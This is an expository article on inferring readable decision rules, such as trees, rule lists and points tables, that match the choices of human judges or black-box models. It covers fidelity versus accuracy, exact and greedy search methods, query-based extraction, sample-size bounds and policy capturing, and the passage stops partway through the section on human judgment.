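# Inferring readable decision rules that match human choices and black-box recommendations

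## What it means to match decisions with a readable rule

A decision rule is a short procedure that turns the facts of a case into a decision, such as admitting a patient if the oxygen level is low, or refusing a loan if the applicant has no job and wants a large sum. Inferring a rule from decisions means starting with choices already made and searching for a procedure that would have made nearly the same ones. The teacher is the person, group or model that made the original choices. By the 1950s, psychologists were fitting formulas to clinicians' judgments. Work with machines as teachers began later. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to the end of the 1980s, when the computer scientist Stephen Gallant published a routine for extracting if-then rules from a simple neural network.

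### People and black boxes as teachers

Many human experts cannot state the rules they follow. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production planner who knows from experience that mixing too many product families in one plant causes bottlenecks, but who may never have put this into words. An analyst sees little besides the finished schedules. Researchers can instead collect many judgments and infer the rule from them. In policy capturing, as described in *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*, respondents judge a series of simulated scenarios with varying attributes, and the researcher uses regression to estimate how much each attribute affected their judgments.

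People also judge the same case differently on different occasions. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people, using nine pieces of information about each person, then rate the same profiles again several days later. The reliability of their ratings was 0.88 and 0.84, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same profile every time, so no fixed rule could have matched both rounds of either judge exactly.

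A black box is a model whose outputs an observer can see but whose workings the observer cannot understand. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) include both models with hidden internals and models whose internals are visible but mean nothing to a human reader, such as the weights of a neural network. They assume that the observer can query the model as many times as necessary, as in a court dispute or when a manufacturer stress-tests a component. This is a large practical advantage over learning from a human, since a model can decide on ten thousand invented patients overnight and a medical consultant cannot. Specialists call the readable model that stands in for the black box a surrogate model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) states the usual justification for using one, which is narrower than it sounds: if the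 surrogate is similar enough to the black box, analysts can interpret it in the black box's place.

People want such a rule for different reasons. Some want to understand the teacher. Holani and colleagues mention training novices, who could read in a page what an expert picked up over years. An auditor wants to catch the teacher doing something it should not. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a rule built on the COMPAS data, a set of records about American defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. The rule labels defendants "high risk" if they are aged 39 or under, African-American and repeat offenders. A defence lawyer who can read the rule could contest the condition on race.

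Others want the rule to give advice. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes "bootstrapping", in which an equation fitted to a judge's past judgments supports or replaces the judge. The equation applies the judge's weights more consistently than the judge does. A rule can also replace a machine. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) says that for high-stakes decisions, people may want to remove the black box completely.

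### One decision written four ways

A hypothetical emergency department decides whom to admit using three predicates (yes-or-no questions about the case): whether blood oxygen is below 92%, whether the patient is 70 or older, and whether the patient has a fever. Here is one admission rule in four common forms.

| Form | The rule |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Is oxygen below 92%? If yes, admit. If no, is the patient 70 or older? If no, send home. If yes, is there a fever? If yes, admit; if no, send home. |
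| Ordered rule list | If oxygen is below 92%, admit. Else if the patient is under 70, send home. Else if there is a fever, admit. Else send home. |
| Unordered rule set | Admit if oxygen is below 92%, or if the patient is 70 or older and has a fever. Otherwise send home. |
| Points table | Oxygen below 92%: 2 points. Aged 70 or older: 1 point. Fever: 1 point. Admit at 2 points or more. |

Three predicates allow eight kinds of patient, and all four versions treat all eight alike. They do not read alike, though.

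Each path from the top of the tree to an end point, or leaf, is a string of conditions joined by "and", as *ReasonX* (2026) explains. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) turns a tree into a rule set mechanically, by grouping the leaves by decision and joining the paths in each group with "or". For the tree above, this gives "low oxygen, or normal oxygen and 70 or older and fever". The words "normal oxygen" are redundant because the rule already covers all low-oxygen patients, and removing them gives the rule set in the table. Logicians call an "or" of "ands" disjunctive normal form. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) gives the pattern (f1 and f2 and f6) or (f3 and f4) or f5, in which each of the three parts is sufficient on its own, so a reader can stop after finding one that is satisfied.

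A line in an ordered rule list can't be understood on its own, because it applies only when none of the lines above it do. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec) gives an example learned from medical records, in which the third line assigns diabetes to patients of 60 and over with a body-mass score of at least 0.2. Because of the two lines above it, this rule covers only patients who meet those conditions, are not at risk of depression, and are not smokers of 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Unordered sets avoid this problem, but when there are several possible decisions, rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case, or no rule may apply, so the designer needs a tie-breaker and a default. In the paper's datasets, the tie-breaker or the default was needed 14% to 22% of the time.

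Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that trees, lists and unordered sets can all express the same decisions, but points tables cannot express all of them. Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that points tables deliberately leave out interactions, so each fact adds its score whatever the other facts are. Suppose a doctor admits only patients who have signs a and b together, or c and d together. For a points table to match these decisions, the scores for a and b must together reach the threshold, and so must those for c and d, so the four scores must total at least twice the threshold. But a and c together must fall short, as must b and d, so the same four scores must also total less than twice the threshold, which is impossible. Other decisions are simpler to write as a points table. "At least three of these six signs"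 is a trivial points table, while the equivalent rule set needs twenty rules, one for every trio of signs. Choosing the rule family, the set of rules a method may choose from, therefore settles part of the answer before anyone looks at the data.

### The formal problem

Write T(x) for the teacher's decision in case x, g(x) for the rule's decision, and G for the rule family. Over n cases, disagreement is the share on which the two differ:

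D(g) = (number of cases where g(x) ≠ T(x)) / n

Fidelity is 1 − D(g), and researchers normally measure it on cases that played no part in finding the rule. Since a large enough tree can copy almost anything, the problem needs some brake on size. There are two standard ways to apply one:

Penalty: choose g in G to minimise D(g) + λ · size(g)

Limit: choose g in G to minimise D(g), subject to size(g) ≤ k

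The number λ is the amount each unit of size adds to the penalty. Vidal and Ferry give the penalised version in a more general form, with any measure of mismatch in place of D and any measure of complexity in place of size. They add that methods for fitting trees or lists to true outcomes can be used directly by replacing the true labels with the teacher's outputs. A rule learned this way is therefore in error whenever it differs from the teacher, even if the teacher was wrong.

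Definitions of "size" and "disagreement" vary. Lakkaraju and colleagues count rules separately from the predicates in each rule. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, capped their trees at 15 internal nodes, but a single node could hold a test such as "at least two of these three", which they counted as three symbols. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) computes disagreement by adding up each rule's mismatches, so a case counts twice if it is a mismatch for two rules.

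The emergency department saw 100 patients and admitted 30. Rule A has one condition, low oxygen. Rule B is the three-condition rule from the table above. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the same 100 patients to choose and score the rule, which a real study should avoid.

| Rule | Conditions | Admissions missed | Extra admissions | Fidelity | Penalised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
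| Admit nobody | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Rule A | 1 | 6 | 4 | 90% | 0.10 + λ |
| Rule B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 93% | 0.07 + 3λ |

The clause about age and fever adds two conditions to rule A. It recovers four of the six admissions that rule A misses, but it also admits one patient whom the hospital sent home. Rule A has the lower total when 0.10 + λ is less than 0.07 + 3λ, that is, when λ exceeds 0.015. Rule B is therefore better only if the reader will accept an extra condition for a gain of less than 1.5 patients in a hundred. Above λ = 0.20, the best choice is to admit nobody, a rule with no conditions that still agrees with the hospital 70% of the time. Compared with that baseline, rule A removes 20 of the 30 disagreements and rule B removes 23.

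A size limit selects rule A if it allows one or two conditions and rule B if it allows three. It can also select a rule that no penalty would. If there is also a two-condition rule with a disagreement of 0.09, a limit of two conditions selects it, but no value of λ does, because it beats rule A only when λ is below 0.01 and beats rule B only when λ is above 0.02. An analyst who tries many values of λ and sees only rules A and B may wrongly conclude that there is no useful rule between them.

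Fidelity can differ from one part of a rule to another, so *ReasonX* gives a separate fidelity figure for each leaf of a surrogate tree. Rule A admits 28 patients. The hospital admitted 24 of them, so the rule's "admit" decisions match 86% of the time. The rule sends the other 72 patients home, which matches the hospital's decision for 66 of them, or 92%. A single fidelity figure can also mislead because of how researchers choose the test cases.

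### Agreeing, being right, and working the same way

High fidelity is evidence that the rule makes the same decisions as the teacher. It does not imply that those decisions are correct or that the teacher uses this rule internally, though readers easily assume both.

Correctness has its own measure. Task accuracy is the share of cases in which a decision is right in the world, and Zhou defines it by the same formula as fidelity with the right answer put in the teacher's place. Suppose a later review finds that the hospital decided correctly for 85 of its 100 patients. Rule A departs from the hospital on 10. Because there are only two options, each departure either corrects a mistake or spoils a good decision:

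rule's accuracy = teacher's accuracy + mistakes corrected − good decisions spoiled

Rule A's fidelity of 90% does not determine its accuracy. If all 10 departures fall among the hospital's 15 mistakes, rule A is right in 95 cases. If all 10 fall among the hospital's 85 good decisions, it is right in 75. If the departures fall on good and bad decisions in proportion, about 1.5 correct a mistake and 8.5 spoil a good decision, for an accuracy of 78%. A rule with perfect fidelity would have the hospital's own accuracy of 85%, because it would repeat every decision, including the mistakes.

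Craven and Shavlik's experiments show the effect in real data. Their method, TREPAN, queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree that imitates it. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7% of test cases. By the formula above, the 14.3 points of disagreement consist of roughly 8.7 where only the network was right and 5.7 where only the tree was. The tree therefore corrected more than half of the network's errors, but a score based only on fidelity counts each correction as a failure.

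Zhou concluded that the right measure depends on the purpose. On this view, someone who wants an accurate readable system should ignore fidelity, while accuracy should be ignored when the goal is to understand the network. Bewley adds that a surrogate that outperforms its black box is bad for understanding, since it may hide the black box's limitations. Their argument is sound for those two aims taken separately, but it offers less guidance on a rule given as advice to the expert it was copied from, who may care about both.

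The claim about inner working is the hardest to establish, as the four versions of the admission rule show. A doctor who adds up points and a doctor who works down the tree admit exactly the same patients, so we could not tell them apart from any record of their admissions. Hoffman made the same point about clinical judges in 1960. If the sum X + Y predicts a judge's ratings, then so does the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, which is the same quantity calculated differently (when the sum is positive). He wrote that even perfect prediction would not mean that the mental process had been "discovered". He called such models paramorphic, a term from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share the formula CaCO₃ but differ in crystal structure.

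When the teacher is a neural network, researchers can sometimes inspect how it computes its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the language model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is a readable rule that gives the right output for this sum, but it is not how the model computed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and proposed a mechanism even less like the schoolbook method, in which the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices.

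For many purposes, it doesn't matter how the decisions are reached. An auditor checking whether a lender's model refuses one group more often needs only the model's decisions. The method matters when the record doesn't cover a new case. Suppose the oxygen monitor is broken and the patient is 75 with a fever. The doctor who adds points already has two, which is enough to admit the patient, but the doctor who works down the tree can't answer the first question without an oxygen reading.

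## Searching for the rule that disagrees least

The emergency department example compared only three candidate rules. With 20 predicates, there are about 194 billion ways to fill in a tree three questions deep: 20 choices for the first question, 19 for each of the two below it, 18 for each of the four below those, and two possible decisions at each of the eight leaves. A fourth level raises the number to about 3.5 × 10²³. No program can score all of these trees, so search methods differ mainly in which ones they skip.

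The same methods can copy a teacher or predict true outcomes, such as whether a defendant reoffends, so experiments on true outcomes still show how well the search works.

### Growing a tree one question at a time

The most common approach grows the tree from the top. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe the recipe behind the standard programs CART and C4.5. At each point in the tree, the program takes the cases that have reached it, tries every predicate, and keeps the one that best separates the cases by decision. It repeats this in each branch until, for example, too few cases remain, and it may prune the tree afterwards. Computer scientists call such a search greedy, because it takes the best immediate step and never revisits it. A common measure of separation is entropy, which is 0 when every case in a group has the same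 decision and 1 when the group is evenly split:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of cases in the group that have one of the two decisions. The program picks the predicate that gives the lowest average entropy across the two branches, weighted by the number of cases in each.

The question that predicts best on its own can lead to a worse tree when it is asked first. Suppose a clinic gives every patient two tests for an infection, and the doctor orders a third whenever the two disagree. Of 100 patients, 25 have each combination of results, so 50 get a third test. According to the records, 30 of the 50 patients who get a third test have a cough, as do 20 of the 50 who don't. Within each group, the patients with a cough are split evenly between the two possible combinations of results.

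| First question | Third tests among "yes" patients | Third tests among "no" patients | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was test 1 positive? | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.000 |
| Was test 2 positive? | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.000 |
| Is there a cough? | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.971 |

The greedy program starts with the cough, which has nothing to do with the doctor's reasoning. If the tree can have only two levels, every group still splits 60 to 40 whichever test comes next, so the tree's fidelity is 60%. A tree that starts with test 1 and then uses test 2 matches the doctor every time. With a third level, the greedy tree could also match the doctor every time, but it would need eight leaves instead of four.

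Babbar and colleagues prove that this can happen at any depth. For each depth, there are data on which a greedy tree does barely better than chance, while a search that looks partway ahead is almost always right. The gap is usually smaller on real data. They cite comparisons in which the best possible tree was one or two percentage points more accurate than the greedy tree on average, and as much as ten points more accurate on some datasets. Greedy trees can also be larger than necessary. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that on a classic test problem called Monk 2, CART's tree has 16 leaves, while the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size has nine. Someone who has to read the tree may care more about seven extra leaves than about a point of accuracy.

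### Ruling out many rules at once

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) note in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that finding the best tree is NP-hard. An algorithm that did it in time that grew only polynomially with the size of the problem would therefore prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question. *RS-ORT* (2025) cites the classic proof by Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest (1976), which concerns trees that identify an unknown object with the fewest tests on average. Malioutov and Meel (2018) say in *MLIC* that essentially all exact versions of learning readable classifiers are NP-hard.

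These results apply to the general problem, in which the rule's size has no fixed limit. A small, fixed limit makes the search routine. For example, twenty predicates give only 9,921 conjunctions ("and" conditions) of up to three literals, where a literal is a predicate or its negation. A laptop can score them all in moments.

Hard problems often have easy instances. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a program called CORELS that finds the ordered rule list with the lowest total of

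R = errors / n + λK

where K is the number of rules, not counting the final "else". CORELS builds lists from the top down. In an ordered list, a later rule cannot change the decision on a case that an earlier rule has already caught, so the errors of the first k rules are permanent. Every list that starts with those rules must have a total of at least

b = (errors among cases caught by the first k rules) / n + λk

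If b is no lower than the total of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards every list that starts with those opening rules. This strategy is called branch and bound.

For example, take 100 patients and λ = 0.01, so an extra rule adds as much to the total as one error. The best list so far has three rules and nine errors, for a total of 0.12. CORELS then considers lists that begin "if there is a fever, admit". That rule applies to 40 patients, 11 of whom the hospital sent home. The bound is 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12, so no list that begins this way can beat the current best, even if it makes no errors on the other 60 patients. If there are 20 conditions to choose from, this calculation eliminates 6,176 lists of up to four rules. If the rule had made ten errors, the bound would be 0.11 and the one-rule list could still beat the current best. Any longer list would total at least 0.12, so CORELS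 would score the one-rule list and skip its extensions.

The same objective allows other shortcuts. A rule that catches less than a share λ of the cases cannot be in the best list, because removing it would lower the penalty by λ and raise the error rate by less than λ. In the example, a list that beats 0.12 must have fewer than 12 rules, since the penalty for 12 rules is already 0.12. When several openings contain the same rules in different orders, CORELS keeps only the best order. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this step. Another shortcut helps when the teacher is a person. If two patients have identical records and the doctor admitted only one of them, every possible list gets one of the two wrong, so the search can count that error in advance.

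In tests with hundreds of candidate conditions and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. One of its lists predicts that a defendant will reoffend within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. On data from Broward County, Florida, such lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool.

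If a provably optimal list disagrees with the teacher in 20% of cases, the analyst knows that no other list built from these conditions would do better on these data with the same penalty per rule, and can start looking for new predicates. With a greedy list that disagrees equally often, the analyst can't tell whether a better list exists.

Trees are harder to search than lists because each question opens two branches. GOSDT, a program by Lin and colleagues, adds a penalty of λ for each leaf. It treats some leaves of a partly built tree as final, counts their errors, and adds the penalty for the leaves to get a bound like the one in CORELS. It also avoids solving the same problem twice. For example, patients with low oxygen and a fever form the same group whichever question came first, so GOSDT finds the best subtree for that group once and reuses it. By 2021, according to *Interpretable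 Machine Learning*, the best exact methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no predicates in about ten minutes.

Numerical measurements make the problem much bigger, since every gap between two recorded values is a possible threshold. Some programs save time by ignoring thresholds between neighbouring cases with the same label, but this can lower the best achievable accuracy. Lin and colleagues constructed a small dataset on which it falls from 93.5% to 92.2%.

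Later work has concentrated on speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a black box to guide GOSDT's search. On the COMPAS data and a set of credit records, the guided search reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial tree optimiser. Babbar and colleagues noticed that in near-optimal trees, the questions near the leaves are usually the ones a greedy algorithm would choose. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches exhaustively near the top, fills in the lower levels greedily, and then optimises those lower levels. On a dataset of bicycle rentals it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT. Unlike GOSDT, however, SPLIT does not prove that its tree is the best.

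An even faster variant looks only one level ahead at each step. With n cases, k predicates and a maximum depth of d, its running time grows at most in proportion to nk²d². Looking one level ahead is enough to solve the clinic example. When the program tries each possible first question and completes the rule greedily, starting with test 1 leads to no disagreements, compared with 40 for the cough.

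Many trees are usually nearly as good as the best one. Babbar and colleagues used another version of their program to collect trees whose totals are within 0.01 of the lowest. On a dataset of home-equity loans, it returned 542 trees, 528 of which met that standard. An analyst who publishes one of these as "the rule" behind a lender's decisions leaves out hundreds that fit almost equally well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) also lists near-optimal trees, using an "anytime" search, which the analyst can stop early and still get usable results. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) applies the anytime approach to trees built on numerical measurements.

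### Translating the search into logic

Instead of writing a special search program, an analyst can hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. Malioutov and Meel use MaxSAT, in which a solver sets variables to true or false so as to break the cheapest possible set of constraints. One group of variables records which predicates appear in the rule. Another has one variable per case, which marks the case as an error. The constraints are of three kinds:

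- Unless case i is marked as an error, the rule must give the teacher's decision for it. The solver may never break this constraint.
- Leave each predicate out of the rule. Breaking this costs 1 for each predicate used.
- Mark no case as an error. Breaking this costs λ for each case marked.

The solver therefore minimises the number of predicates plus λ times the number of errors. A larger λ gives errors more weight, which produces a longer and more faithful rule.

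Suppose two patients are both over 70. One has a fever and went home. The other has low oxygen and was admitted. The rule "admit if oxygen is low" has an objective value of 1, because it uses one predicate and makes no errors. "Admit if over 70" has a value of 1 + λ. The empty rule, which admits nobody, has a value of λ. The solver picks the oxygen rule if λ is above 1 and the empty rule if it is below 1.

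The basic encoding produces an "and" of "ors". To get the more familiar "or" of "ands", Malioutov and Meel learn a rule for the opposite decision and negate it. The user can also change the weights, for example to favour predicates that doctors already use, without modifying the solver. Malioutov and Meel report solving problems with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, although some of the solutions were only close to optimal.

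Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, used MaxSAT to find a set of rules for a black box, one for each combination of fidelity and readability that no other rule beats on both counts. After the solver finds one such rule, the method searches separately for more readable rules and for more faithful ones, and continues until it finds no new ones. It can therefore find rules that no value of λ would select, like the two-condition rule in the emergency department example, which has a disagreement of 0.09.

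One of their black boxes decides whether the camera system on an aircraft taxiing along a runway is trustworthy. They print three diagrams that approximate it. The most readable agrees with the black box on 61% of the sampled cases, and the most faithful agrees on 94%. The third agrees on 90% and is nearly as readable as the first. According to this third diagram, the camera is trustworthy in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time of day if it starts within 0.5 metres. Most readers would probably choose this diagram, but a program that returns only one might never have returned it.

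### Scoring overlap as well as errors and size

To keep the rules in an unordered set from contradicting each other, Lakkaraju and colleagues put overlap directly into the objective for their interpretable decision sets. Their program first collects M candidate conditions that occur often enough in the data, the longest of which has L predicates. With N cases, it then looks for the set of rules that maximises a weighted sum of seven terms:

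f₁ = M − number of rules

f₂ = L × M − total number of predicates

f₃ = N × M² − cases shared by pairs of rules with the same decision

f₄ = N × M² − cases shared by pairs of rules with different decisions

f₅ = number of decisions that have at least one rule

f₆ = N × M − wrong decisions, added up over the rules

f₇ = number of cases that at least one rule gets right

The term f₆ discourages false alarms and f₇ discourages missed cases. The term f₅ protects rare decisions, which a search for overall accuracy might ignore. The large constants keep every term from going below zero.

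Maximising this sum is NP-hard, but the sum is submodular, which means that adding a rule to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. The program uses a local search that estimates how much each candidate rule adds to the sum when combined with a random selection of other rules. It adds rules that help and drops rules that hurt until no change is large enough to matter. Because the sum is submodular, the expected result is guaranteed to be at least about two-fifths of the best possible.

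That guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. With 1,000 cases, 100 candidate conditions of up to three predicates, two possible decisions and equal weights, the constants alone add up to 20,100,400, and an empty rule set receives all of that. The terms that reward having rules, f₅ and f₇, can add at most 1,002. A program that returned no rules would therefore get more than 99.99% of the maximum score, far above two-fifths. Because the guarantee ensures almost nothing about fidelity, the case for the method depends on its results.

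On about 150,000 medical records, the method produced 12 rules with an average of 3.2 predicates each, while CN2, an older rule-set learner, produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8. The shorter set was somewhat worse at predicting the diagnoses. Its area under the ROC curve was 61.2, compared with 64.8 for CN2, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, adapted the approach to copying black boxes. Their system, MUSE, writes rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as smokers who do not exercise, and inner rules describe what the black box decides within that group. A user can name the features that should define the groups. MUSE maximises a weighted sum of five terms, where P, O, Q and F are constants that again keep the terms from going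 below zero:

f₁ = P − total number of predicates

f₂ = O − features that appear in both outer and inner conditions

f₃ = Q − cases shared by pairs of rules

f₄ = number of cases that at least one rule covers

f₅ = F − disagreements with the black box, added up over the rules

The user also sets firm limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, seven predicates in any one condition and five groups. MUSE starts with the single best rule, then deletes or swaps rules as long as this improves the score by enough. It repeats the process on the unused candidates and keeps the best result. The result is guaranteed to score at least about one-fifth of the maximum, but large constants weaken this guarantee in the same way.

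Because f₅ adds up disagreements rule by rule, a case that no rule covers never counts as a disagreement. Only f₄ rewards covering it. A user who sets the weight on f₄ too low could get a rule set that looks faithful because it leaves out the difficult cases. The paper therefore reports fidelity separately, as the share of all cases on which the finished set and the black box agree. When copying a five-layer neural network that diagnoses depression, MUSE reached about 80% fidelity with an average of ten predicates per rule, which is still a lot to read, while the other methods needed at least 20.

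### Evolving a population of rules

Evolutionary search can handle objectives that have neither useful bounds nor submodularity, because it only requires a score for each candidate. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026) used it to copy an XGBoost model, a combination of many decision trees, that predicts which small Italian companies will go bankrupt. The data covered 50,718 companies.

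The DEXiRE-EVO system keeps a population of 120 rule lists. In each generation, it swaps sections between pairs of lists and makes random changes, such as moving a threshold, replacing a variable or deleting a rule. It scores every list on fidelity and on how well its variables match those that matter most to the black box, as estimated by a separate technique. The shortlist contains every list that no other list beats on both scores. The search runs for up to 500 generations but stops early if 25 pass without progress.

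Bankruptcies are rare, at about 1.4% of the yearly company records. The authors therefore measure fidelity as balanced accuracy, the average of two agreement rates: one for companies the model flags and one for companies it clears. A rule that never predicted bankruptcy would score only 50%. DEXiRE-EVO averaged 85.6%, compared with 83.2% for an earlier method, DEXiRE. One of its rules, with a fidelity of 85.3%, flags companies in either of two situations:

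- The company is at least nine years old and its cash flow is no more than 2% of its assets.
- The company is between nine and 40 years old and its accumulated losses exceed 8% of its assets.

This is short enough to discuss with a bank manager. However, neither score favors shorter lists, and the search doesn't show how far its best list is from the best possible one. For a small set of yes-or-no predicates, exact search is better.

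### Asking the black box about invented cases

All these searches run short of data as rules become more specific. If 1,000 cases split evenly at each yes-or-no question in a tree, each branch has only about 31 after five questions, and a choice based on 31 cases may be due to chance. When the teacher is a black box, the analyst can query it for more decisions.

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, published in 1996, built a decision tree to match a neural network's outputs. When too few real cases reached a point in the tree, TREPAN generated more that met all the conditions leading to that point and had the network label them. To choose which branch to extend next, it multiplied the share of cases reaching each branch by the rate of disagreement there, so that each new question was added where it could reduce disagreement most.

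Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, developed a version with a mathematical guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model to the real inputs. The authors use a mixture of bell curves that treats each feature separately within each component.
2. At a given point in the tree, draw new inputs from this model, restricted to those that satisfy the conditions on the path so far.
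3. Have the black box label them.
4. Choose the question that best separates the labels, and repeat in each branch.

They compared this with CART, trained only on the real cases with the black box's labels. Both methods could use up to 31 nodes. For the classification tasks, the table gives each tree's F1 score measured against the black box, which is 1 for a perfect copy and falls with missed cases and false alarms.

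| Task | Black box | CART | With invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Wine origin | Random forest | 0.890 | 0.938 |
| Wine origin | Neural network | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Student grades (squared error, lower is better) | Random forest | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The new method also did better when the teacher was a controller that acts step by step to balance a pole on a cart, where agreement rose from 83.8% to 86.8%. It did better in every comparison, but the datasets had only 178 to 569 cases, and differences as small as 0.008 could be noise.

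The extracted trees also helped find mistakes. The researchers trained a model to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until the cancer returned as an input, which reveals the answer. That input appeared in all ten trees they extracted and was the first question in six.

Bastani and colleagues guarantee that, with enough invented cases, the tree becomes practically identical to the greedy tree that unlimited data would produce. Queries therefore remove the errors that come from small samples, but not those that come from short-sighted search. In the clinic example, a million extra patients would not help, because the cough is the best first question if the program looks no further ahead.

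Lu and Ester (2019), in *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation*, got poor results from this kind of tree on a larger problem. Their black box was a neural network trained to predict income level from the census records of 48,842 people. They limited the tree to 24 rules, the number their own method produced. The tree agreed with the network on 82.9% of test cases but found only 22% of the people whom the network labelled positive. Their figures imply that the network labelled about 21% of people positive. A rule that never labelled anyone positive would have agreed with the network about 79% of the time, almost as often as the tree.

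Lu and Ester's own method searches over rule sets, changing one rule or condition at a time. Before each change, it generates cases to compare the most promising options until one is clearly ahead. The method reached 89.7% agreement with these generated cases and 88.4% without them. Using them increased the average rule from 2.4 conditions to 4.4 but reduced the number of rules from 29 to 24.

How the program invents the cases matters too. Lu and Ester first tried drawing values completely at random, but this worked badly, probably because the invented cases did not resemble real people. They did better by taking a real record that fails a rule and changing only the features needed to satisfy it.

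### How many cases are enough

A search that tries thousands of rules will find some that match the teacher partly by luck. There is a simple limit on how much luck can contribute. Let |G| be the number of rules in the family, and n the number of cases, drawn independently from the same population. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the family satisfies

true disagreement ≤ observed disagreement + √((ln |G| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

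The proof starts with one rule chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its observed disagreement is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With |G| rules, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most |G|e^(−2nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root. Since the limit holds for every rule at once, it applies to whichever rule a greedy or exact search returns.

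For the 9,921 conjunctions of up to three literals, with 2,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √((ln 9,921 + ln 20) / 4,000) ≈ √((9.2 + 3.0) / 4,000) ≈ 0.055. If the best conjunction disagrees with the teacher on 10% of the cases, the analyst can be 95% confident that its true disagreement rate is no more than about 15.5%.

The margin would be 2.7 points for a single rule chosen before seeing the data, so searching nearly 10,000 rules only doubles it. Searching the 194 billion trees with three levels of questions, a family about 20 million times larger, raises the margin only to 8.5 points. Reducing the number of cases from 2,000 to 500 has a stronger effect, doubling the margin for the conjunctions to 11 points.

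The analyst has to fix the family of rules before looking at the data. If the analyst studies the records, picks a blood oxygen threshold of 92% and then counts only the rules that use it, the count is too small, because the true family includes every threshold the analyst might have picked.

Torfah and colleagues use a related result to decide how many times to query a black box to find a rule within a chosen distance of the best one in the family. For the 9,921 conjunctions, a distance of five points and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,300 cases. If one of the rules matches the black box perfectly, 244 are enough. Their experiments assume a perfect match, which is optimistic for a small diagram that copies a neural network.

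An analyst would need about 61,000 decisions to reduce the margin for the conjunctions to one point, and only a model could realistically supply that many. The result would hold for real cases only to the extent that they resemble the invented ones.

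## Simple models of individual human judgments

Studies of human judges usually include a few dozen to about a thousand decisions per person, so researchers have mostly used very small families of rules, such as weighted sums of a few facts or trees with a handful of questions.

### Fitting an equation to a judge

In policy capturing, the judge sees the same few facts about every case, which psychologists call cues, and the researcher fits a regression equation to the judge's ratings:

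J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Here J is the rating, the x's are the cues, the b's are their weights, and e is the error. Fitting picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Those weights are the judge's "policy". Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), credits the idea to Henry Wallace, later the US vice-president, who suggested in 1923 that linear models could show what was on a corn judge's mind.

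The method works only if the researcher controls what the judge sees. Hoffman required every cue to be a number or an ordered category, which ruled out a clinician's impressions from an interview. He accepted that such impressions might matter, but thought nobody could measure their contribution if they varied freely from patient to patient.

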